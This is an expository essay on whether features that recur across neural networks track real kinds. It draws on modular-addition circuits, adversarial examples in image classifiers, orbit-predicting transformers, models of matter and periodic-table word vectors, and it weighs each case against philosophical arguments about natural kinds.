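They prove that few frequencies are needed. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$, the right answer will beat every wrong one by at least a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score, with probability $\rho$ or more, provided that

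$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth with 90% probability when $n$ is 59, and eleven are enough when $n$ is 59,000. The number that real networks used also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. When $n$ was 66 (2 × 3 × 11), the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it evenly, as one would expect if they were approximating the theorem.

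The central concept is very permissive, though. An "approximate coset" is any run of consecutive steps around a circle, up to the whole circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron whose activity follows a sine wave fits their theorem. The common feature they found is therefore mostly that the neurons follow sine waves. This is a real discovery, since the networks could have memorised the addition table. The researchers supported it by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves, which left accuracy at 100% in most settings.

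Unlike the other networks, those with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers use every available frequency, which is 29 when $n$ is 59. Adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Other researchers have found similar waves. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network learned modular addition as part of a more complicated arithmetic task, and one neuron's activity almost perfectly matched a theoretical prediction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves. Both this and McCracken and colleagues' account could be true, because voting is one way to combine several approximate lists.

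### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) separates a network's algorithm from its circuit, the neurons that carry it out. The study varied the learning rule, which determines how training changes the weights. Some rules led only to memorisation. All the others led to the same wave-based algorithm, but networks trained with the standard rule used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised that number to 254, while accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

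The two circuits behaved differently when conditions changed, which someone studying only the algorithm would have missed. The larger one was more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The smaller one learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using its idle neurons.

### Numbers in language models

Large language models, which learn from ordinary text, may use similar features. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

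*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. It also uses this mechanism for weekdays and hours. This is surprising because language models also represent the months in a circle, which looks ideal for this question. Evidently, a feature can be present without being used for the task its shape suggests.

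Counting in tens is a human convention, probably because we have ten fingers, and nearly all the text that language models learn from follows it. If every language model has a feature that repeats every ten numbers, the feature may reflect how people write numbers rather than anything about the numbers themselves. The small networks' training data contains no such convention, so their circles are better evidence about arithmetic.

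### The same picture from different networks

Braun and colleagues deliberately built networks that compute the same thing using different representations. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that this also happens without anyone arranging it. They used small networks that receive the coordinates of a point and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train new networks to draw the same pictures.

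The networks produced almost identical pictures but differed internally. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing a single weight could alter the picture in a sensible way, such as opening the mouth. Changing weights in the trained network mostly distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits up things that belong together, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and mixes unrelated things.

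The study covered only a few pictures, and the networks differed in more than their training method, because visitors to the website kept whatever looked promising without aiming at a fixed target. It is unclear how far the result applies to large models, but it raises the possibility that networks trained by gradient descent resemble one another partly because they are fractured in similar ways.

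### At what level do two networks agree?

Whether a clock and a pizza agree depends on how much detail we include.

| Description | Do they agree? | Could the answer have been different? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every sum right | Yes | No, all perfect networks do |
| Represents numbers as waves | Yes | Yes, a network could memorise the table |
| Uses certain frequencies | Sometimes | Yes |
| Multiplies or averages the vectors | Disputed | Yes |
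| Has certain weights | No | Hardly, because the weights start out random |

The first and last rows are not evidence for or against universality, because the choice of description determines the answer in advance. Someone could defend universality by choosing a row higher in the table, where the networks agree, or attack it by choosing a lower one, where they differ.

One safeguard is to make the same measurement on untrained networks. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) measures a network's "chart rank", roughly the number of independent ways the network can vary under a given description. A single network trained on addition modulo 11 had a rank of 1,210 under an unrestricted description and 10 under one that imposed a shared structure. In smaller versions of the task, networks with random weights had the same ranks as trained ones, so the low rank came from the description rather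 than from training.

Philosophers have faced a similar question about minds. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare it to chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. Pawns share no physical property, but "pawn" is still a good category because it lets us explain and predict what happens in a game. On this view, a more abstract description is justified if it reveals regularities that we would miss in the details.

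We can apply Mill's test to each description by asking what else we can infer from it. "Pizza" passes because we can infer which sums will go wrong if we remove all the circles but one. Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy then dropped to zero when the two numbers were certain distances apart, which didn't happen in the clock. McCracken and colleagues' description also passes, because it lets us predict how the number of frequencies grows, though not which sums will fail. As with "camera eye" and "vertebrate eye", both categories can be projectible, each for different properties. So there needn't be one correct level of description, but researchers who claim that two networks share a feature should say what we can infer about the second network from the first.

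McGrath and Russin also point out that we can ignore what chess pieces are made of only because we already know the rules. Someone who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from the pieces' shapes. Researchers who study modular addition know the rules too, and mathematicians had worked out the theory of waves and representations long before anyone trained these networks. This knowledge made the features much easier to recognise, but also easier to read into a network that worked in some other way. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a network that recognises wolves ought to contain.

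## Adversarial features that networks share and people do not see

Researchers recognised the waves in modular addition networks because they already knew the mathematics. Networks trained on photographs share some features that nobody expected and that people can't see in the pictures. If recurrence is evidence that a feature is real, it should be evidence for these features too, even though they don't match any category that people use.

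### Small changes that fool many networks

In a well-known example, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people can't tell the two versions apart. A network classified the original correctly but classified the altered version as a gibbon. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. They usually make these pictures by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels to favour a wrong answer instead of adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error.

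Tiny changes to each pixel can be enough to alter a network's output because their effects add up over so many pixels. Suppose a network adds up 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Raising every value with a weight of 1 by one and lowering every value with a weight of −1 by one increases the total by 150,000. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by only about 390.

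A change to a picture that is designed to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have different architectures and were trained on different pictures. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples only exploit accidents in how one network fitted its training data.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes exploit real patterns that help networks classify ordinary pictures. Let $y$ be 1 for wolves and −1 for huskies, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of a feature in picture $x$, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent makes the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

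$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

For example, ear shape might have an average of 0.8, which small changes can reduce only to 0.7. A faint fur pattern might have an average of 0.5, which small changes to many pixels can reduce to −1.5, so that it indicates the wrong animal. The fur pattern is then useful but non-robust.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then picked a new class for each training picture, changed the picture slightly so that the network would choose that class, and relabelled it to match. The largest permitted change, spread evenly, would move each pixel value by about two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these pictures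 and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new classes at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every frog became a "horse". They repeated both versions with nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
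| Changed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because over half of the original classes in the nine groups are dog breeds, so a network that always answered "dog" might score nearly 60%. But neither set of new labels would have taught a network to favour that answer.

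The version with the next class on the list is more convincing, because a network that learned from what people see in those pictures would consistently mislabel new ones, for example by calling dogs "frogs". The CIFAR-10 network instead gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes using a network trained to resist them, which relies much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on those pictures gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time.

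"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the robust features. An ordinary network trained on it classified 85.4% of normal test pictures correctly, and 48.2% after small adversarial changes. A network trained on the original pictures classified 95.3% of normal test pictures correctly, but only 4.5% after the same kind of changes. Both networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the training pictures must be partly responsible for the vulnerability to adversarial changes.

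Finally, they trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned the most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with changes made for the original network. Five is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if adversarial changes transfer because networks share non-robust features.

### Replies and a rival explanation

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Small changes to a picture can shift this feature by 0.1. With random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, now at 1.1, and half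 are dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so a network can learn that higher values go with cats. If all the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, however, they are all at −0.9, and the network would learn the wrong answer from the feature. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7% accuracy in that version.

Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network trained only on unaltered pictures with wrong labels can still learn to classify ordinary pictures. He considers the original experiments a special case of learning from another model's errors. Suppose a network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A second network that learns from this mistake can pick up the same association. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the first network can only pass on useful features if it has some. That seems right, but it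 also means the second network didn't discover the features independently. Better evidence for recurrence comes from adversarial changes that also fool networks trained separately in the normal way.

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect faults in one network rather than patterns in the data. These examples didn't transfer to other networks, and new networks trained on them couldn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples are like this. Testing for transfer is therefore a useful way to distinguish shared patterns from the faults of a single network.

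*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that adversarial changes exploit superposition, in which features have slightly overlapping directions. If 50 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises "gibbon" by 1, even though none of the changes would matter alone.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to fool. Training the networks to resist adversarial changes reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders. These reconstructed the activations better in versions trained to be more robust, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

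Ilyas and colleagues' account could explain the ResNet18 result too, because a network that drops its non-robust features has fewer features to store. The two accounts are compatible, but they have different implications for realism. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the pattern that makes a panda look like a gibbon to a network may be a mixture of unrelated features that happen to overlap with "gibbon". The same mixture could fool several networks if they stored their features in similar ways. Even if each feature in it were real, the mixture wouldn't be a good candidate for a natural kind.

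### Why the case is hard for both sides

Realists often argue that a feature tracks a natural kind because it recurs across networks and helps classify new pictures. Many non-robust features seem to do both, so a realist who accepts dog detectors on these grounds can't reject non-robust features just because we have no names for them.

Adversarial features are also a problem for sceptics, because analysts' expectations can't explain features that analysts did not expect and could not see. Photographers could hardly have chosen their pictures for these features either, although their cameras and file formats may have added some of them.

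People may see some of what the networks respond to, though. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people many types of adversarial pictures and asked them to guess how a computer would label each one. Their guesses matched the networks' labels at rates well above chance. But some of these pictures were nonsense images with visible shapes, so the result may not apply to changes too small to notice.

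A simple example of an unfamiliar feature is a fine texture typical of sweaters. Freiesleben suggests that people don't rely on such a texture because other signs of a sweater are easier to recognise from a distance. He suspects that the predictively useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. If so, recurrence could be good evidence that networks find real patterns without being evidence that human concepts are the right ones.

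The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues don't show that networks have found unfamiliar kinds, because the researchers define a useful feature by its correlation with labels that people chose. A non-robust pattern that predicts "frog" may be an unfamiliar sign of a familiar kind, much as a new laboratory test can detect a known disease. To establish that a pattern tracks an unfamiliar kind, researchers would have to show that it groups things in a new way and that the new groups support further inferences.

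### Green emeralds and grue ones

Ordinary tests of accuracy can't establish this. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why with an invented property, *grue*. Something is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But only the second implies that an emerald first found in 2031 will be blue.

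We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse, blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because people have long used it to make predictions. Quine thought evolution gives a better reason, since ancestors who noticed the wrong similarities would have been less likely to survive.

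Testing a network on held-out pictures from the same collection is like examining more emeralds before 2030, so success on that test doesn't show that a pattern is projectible.

Evolution didn't equip us to notice non-robust features. But Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this doesn't make them unsuitable for science, because Quine expected mature sciences to replace our inborn sense of similarity. Many birds can see real colour differences in plumage that most people can't, and networks might likewise find real patterns that people miss.

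### Useful artefacts

Buckner thinks researchers have overlooked the possibility that some non-robust features are artefacts, which fall between real patterns and random noise. Artefacts, in his sense, are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as a lens flare in a photograph. Another example is the Doppler effect, which makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to fall as the train passes. Someone who didn't understand the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but meteorologists use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

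Buckner's closest comparison comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.09 near the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help a doctor time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

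Artefacts can also recur across networks. Some networks that generate pictures produced faint checkerboard patterns because of how one type of layer worked. Any network with such a layer might produce them, so their recurrence would reflect the design of the networks rather than the things in the pictures. Researchers could reduce the effect once they knew the cause.

Others see non-robust features as flaws of particular datasets and architectures that researchers should remove. Networks do learn superficial associations, such as the one between wolves and snow. Freiesleben identifies a different flaw in the panda example. Even if the fur has some texture typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. On this view, the feature could be real, and the network's mistake would be to give it too much weight.

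Buckner can accept that many non-robust features are flaws, but he argues that we need to know where a feature comes from before we discard it. He suggests applying many different machine-learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact. This could expose an artefact of one architecture, but not one that the camera added to the data.

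### Data from a different source

A better test is whether the pattern still predicts correctly on data gathered by a different process. For example, a passenger on a train doesn't hear its horn change pitch as someone beside the track does, and a second camera at another angle won't show a lens flare in the same place.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, down from 63.3% on the original test pictures, while the one trained on the next class on the list scored 44%, about the same as before. The features are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the original test set. However, CIFAR-10.1 closely follows the original procedure and takes its pictures from the same larger collection, so both sets could share any pattern that came from how the pictures were gathered or shrunk.

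A stronger test would use photographs of the same ten classes taken with different cameras, chosen by different people and shrunk by a different method. Most networks lose some accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, so the test should also include a network that relies mainly on robust features, for comparison. If only the network that relied on non-robust features fell to chance (10%), those features would probably be artefacts of how the original collection was made. If that network still did well, the shared-data explanation would be much weaker.

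Testing on new photographs alone can't rule out an artefact of the networks, because such an artefact could appear with any picture, just as the overshoot appears with any signal that jumps. Researchers could check for an artefact by comparing the network's groups with measurements that involve neither photographs nor networks. Suppose a non-robust feature divided pictures of what zoologists considered one species of frog into two groups, and DNA tests later showed that the groups were separate species. The feature would then correspond to a real division that the zoologists had missed.

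## Models of planets, molecules and elements, where the kinds are known

Scientists already know the law that governs a planet's motion and how to classify the chemical elements. Researchers can therefore check whether networks that predict well, or agree with one another, have found the same law or classification. By contrast, zoologists would have to run DNA tests to find out whether a network had really separated two species of frog.

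### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, but Newton's law also explains tides and falling apples.

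Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no planet will move.

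They then tested what the network had learned by giving it new tasks with very few examples. Someone who thinks in terms of masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn any quantity that depends on them. The test has five steps:

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newton's theory, the state determines what happens next.
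2. Invent 100 small tasks. Each has 100 examples and assigns every moment a number that depends only on its state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each task, which researchers call fine-tuning.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new moments, and record which moments receive similar answers from copy after copy.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the results.

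The network often gave similar answers for moments with very different states, and different answers for moments with very similar states. If it worked with states, it would treat moments with similar states alike.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, using thousands of simulated solar systems. They took five random samples of its predictions, calling each sample a galaxy, and had a program search for a short formula that fitted each one.

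| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. When the program analysed the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time, so the search itself works.

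Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits the network's predictions well, the search may settle on a different formula each time even though the network did the same thing throughout. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't reliably identify what the predictions follow instead.

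The task was also harder than it looks, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the orbit doesn't reveal that mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit if they start from the same place at the same velocity. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which both move noticeably. For that network, the formula was $m_1e^{-r}$. This force at least weakens with distance, but going from $r = 10$ to $r = 20$ would divide it by about 22,000, compared with 4 under Newton's law.

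In a smaller test, three commercial language models received a planet's positions and a few of the forces on it, not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions of the forces at the remaining positions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three.

### Did the test erase the law?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it might destroy the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They looked for a fixed weighted sum of its activations that would predict the force. On 50 sets of simulations unlike the training data, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw inputs. When they searched for a formula,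 they found a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain why the network did badly on our solar system, where all the planets share one sun. It explains the five formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars differed in mass.

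A correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, distance alone has a correlation of −0.96 with $1/r^2$. A network that had learned only the distance to the sun could therefore score as well over that range. Internò and colleagues also picked the layer that did best on the same 50 test sets, which probably raised the score somewhat.

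Both groups may be right, because they tested different things. Activations can contain information about the force even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. Freiesleben's standard for representing a concept also requires evidence that the network uses this information.

### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector. The network therefore had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clusters, which made distances hard to work out.

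Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with noise added to make the networks robust to their own small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use, then tested how well a weighted sum of its activations recovered either the force or the shape of the ellipse. The table gives the share of the variation in the force or shape that the sum explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
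|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t$$

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line, and the third adds the sun's pull. In these simulations, $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. A planet that moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20), but the sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate. This gives (0.98, 0.20), the next point on a circular orbit. Two positions are enough only because every simulated sun had the same mass. If the masses varied, as in the original experiment, the network would need at least a third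 position to calculate the strength of the sun's pull.

The network with access to 100 positions predicted better than the one with two, because errors in single positions matter less to a whole ellipse. The better predictor therefore had the less fundamental description, which is awkward for Huh and colleagues, who expect better prediction to bring networks closer to reality. Kepler's description isn't false, and it is projectible, since part of an ellipse is enough to infer the rest, but Newton's law supports inferences about many more things. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would also cope better with unfamiliar situations.

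As with the clock and pizza algorithms, a design choice determined which solution the networks learned. If every laboratory had used long contexts, all their networks might have learned ellipses, and a researcher could have mistaken this recurrence for evidence that ellipses are the fundamental description.

### Five designs that group boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer example of shared features that depend on the task. They trained networks of five designs to predict moves in the board game Othello, and nearly all of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. But on the researchers' test, the networks didn't reliably distinguish one board from another. All five designs treated two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both.

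A network needs exactly that grouping to predict a legal move, so it isn't surprising that very different architectures learned it. The grouping is less useful for other questions, such as which player has more pieces. The same grouping can therefore recur across architectures because the networks had the same task, even when the world contains a more informative grouping.

The Othello results also cast doubt on the test, which evidently failed to detect something the trained transformer had learned about the board. The transformer did no better on the test than a copy that started from random weights, and in one respect it did worse. But after further training on who has more pieces, it answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.4% for the copy.

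### Fifty-nine models of matter

These experiments compared networks with a known law, while *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared networks with each other. It covers 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some process the positions of atoms, others process strings such as "CCO" (ethanol) or a protein's sequence, and a few are general language models.

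Their main measure is a version of CKA that counts a pair of inputs only if, in both networks, the second input is among the 25 nearest neighbours of the first. They typically used 50,000 structures from each collection.

Models that process small molecules as strings listing atoms and bonds agreed with models that process atomic positions. According to Edamadaka and colleagues, this agreement was stronger than the best results for images and text. It is also easier to explain, because the molecules tested were close to their most stable shapes, so the strings leave out little about the shape. This makes the two formats close to the lossless records that Huh and colleagues assumed. Models of protein sequences and protein structures agreed almost twice as strongly as the best pairs for small molecules.

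The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more it resembled UMA Medium, the most accurate model.

Shared data could produce much of this pattern. The test materials came from the OMat24 collection, which was also part of UMA's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 should be both more accurate on those materials and more similar to UMA, whether or not accuracy itself makes models more alike. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models with the same training data and different architectures were more alike than models with the same architecture and different data. But they also report that models within a family became more similar to UMA as they grew and improved, which differences in training data are less likely to explain.

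The known answers in this case are also limited, because the energies come from density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave, and not from laboratory measurements. If the approximation is wrong about some material, models that predict the calculated energies accurately will converge on the same error.

### Unfamiliar molecules

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models on OMol25, which includes large molecules quite unlike the materials most of the models were trained on. Nearly all the models did badly. Their representations were less alike in which molecules were close neighbours, but more alike in overall arrangement.

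This combination makes sense if the models had all lost the same information. Suppose they represented little about an unfamiliar molecule except its size. They would all arrange the molecules from small to large and agree almost perfectly, while leaving out nearly everything a chemist cares about. On unfamiliar molecules, sharing an architecture also made models more alike than sharing training data did. The shared-data explanation therefore accounts for more of the agreement than the shared-bias explanation on familiar inputs, but less on unfamiliar ones.

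A high score for overall agreement can therefore mean either that models have converged on something accurate or that they share the same gaps. This affects another of Edamadaka and colleagues' results. They measured overall agreement on a collection of small molecules that was also unfamiliar to many of the models, and interpreted higher scores among better models as convergence. One model, MACE-OFF, was accurate on these molecules but unlike the other good models. They suggest that it had settled on a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. Disagreement with the majority is weak evidence for this. The stronger evidence they give is that another leading model did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied test.

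### Networks that predict what an action will do

A world model, in the narrower sense used in robotics, is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. The predictors shared the same basic design, but each took its input from a different ready-made image network.

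Predictors that used transformer-based image networks generally became more similar to a reference predictor, as measured by mKNN, during the first part of training. This similarity usually fell at first and then recovered, so it didn't simply come from the image networks. A predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional image network, remained very different from the reference.

ResNet's predictor performed worst in four of the environments, so its low similarity could reflect poor learning rather than a different architecture. But in the maze it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three predictors that were much more similar to the reference (72–74%). So a network can do a task about as well as others without sharing their arrangement.

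A simulator records exactly where every object is, so researchers could compare the shared arrangement with the true one. Li and colleagues compared the networks only with each other, and they say their measures don't prove that the networks recovered physical laws.

### The periodic table in word vectors

Chemistry allows a more direct check, because chemists agree on which elements belong together. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word vectors on the abstracts of materials science papers. The training relied on which words appear near each other and used no other information about chemistry. The vectors for the elements still formed groups much like those in the periodic table.

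Onwuli, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *Element similarity in high-dimensional materials representations*, compared element vectors derived from text, physical properties, crystal structures and neural networks, and found that the elements clustered into familiar groups. *Element2Vec* (2025) builds element vectors from text to predict the elements' properties.

The difficulty is that chemists have written about the periodic table for over 150 years. A program could learn that sodium resembles potassium because people describe them reacting in similar ways, or because textbooks call both alkali metals. To see the difference, suppose we count how often each of four elements appears near certain words and use the counts as vectors.

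| Element | "salt" | "water" | "lamp" | "alkali metal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Potassium | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Neon | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Francium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The cosine similarity of sodium and potassium is 0.91, compared with 0.35 for sodium and neon. If we delete the last column, the figures become 0.81 and 0.49, so sodium is still closer to potassium. But francium is so rare and unstable that nobody has ever collected enough of it to see, and in this example people mention only its place in the table. Its similarity to sodium is 0.70 with the last column, but deleting that column leaves no data on francium. The program would have found the group for sodium and potassium in how people use the words, but copied francium's group from what people say about its place in the table.

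In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report an experiment of this kind on the circle that months form in language models. They trace the circle to how often two months appear together, which depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The circle largely survived when they removed every sentence that named two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that affects many other words too. For example, January and February would both still appear near "snow".

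One could do the same for the elements by removing every sentence that mentions two elements, names a group or refers to the periodic table. This wouldn't remove all human classification, because chemists who know the table may choose to run the same experiments on sodium and potassium. A cleaner test would use only chemical writing from before 1869, when Dmitri Mendeleev published his first version of the table.

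The groups also exist outside the text. Kusaba, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave a program measured properties of the elements, and it arranged them in a table like Mendeleev's (*Recreation of the Periodic Table with an Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithm*). So the word vectors match real kinds. It is uncertain whether the program could have found those kinds if chemists hadn't found them first.

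Successful predictions are better evidence than a familiar-looking table. Onwuli and colleagues used the similarity of element vectors to predict how the atoms in simple two-element solids are arranged. The vectors could do better than a traditional rule based on the relative sizes of the atoms. Success with vectors learned only from text would be the most convincing evidence for the question about text, since vectors based on crystal structures already contain some of the information being predicted. Tshitoyan and colleagues reported that vectors learned from older abstracts could pick out promising materials years before anyone published their discovery. Copying a textbook classification can't easily explain that result.

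### Testing networks on a kind they have not been told about

Each of the three cases challenges a different part of the realist's argument. The orbit network predicted accurately without using the law that generated its data, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has found the right structure. Agreement between networks doesn't show this either, because the models of matter had more similar overall arrangements for unfamiliar molecules than for familiar ones, even though they represented the unfamiliar ones poorly. The word vectors matched real kinds, but people had already described those kinds in the training text.

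The history of chemistry suggests an experiment that would avoid all three problems. Mendeleev's first table had no place for the noble gases, because chemists discovered argon only in 1894 and recognised the rest of the group after that. Researchers could train several networks of different designs on measurements of every element except the noble gases, then give them a few measurements of helium, neon and argon. If the networks represented these gases as a new group, and predicted the withheld properties of one from data on the other two, they would have found a known kind without being given its label.
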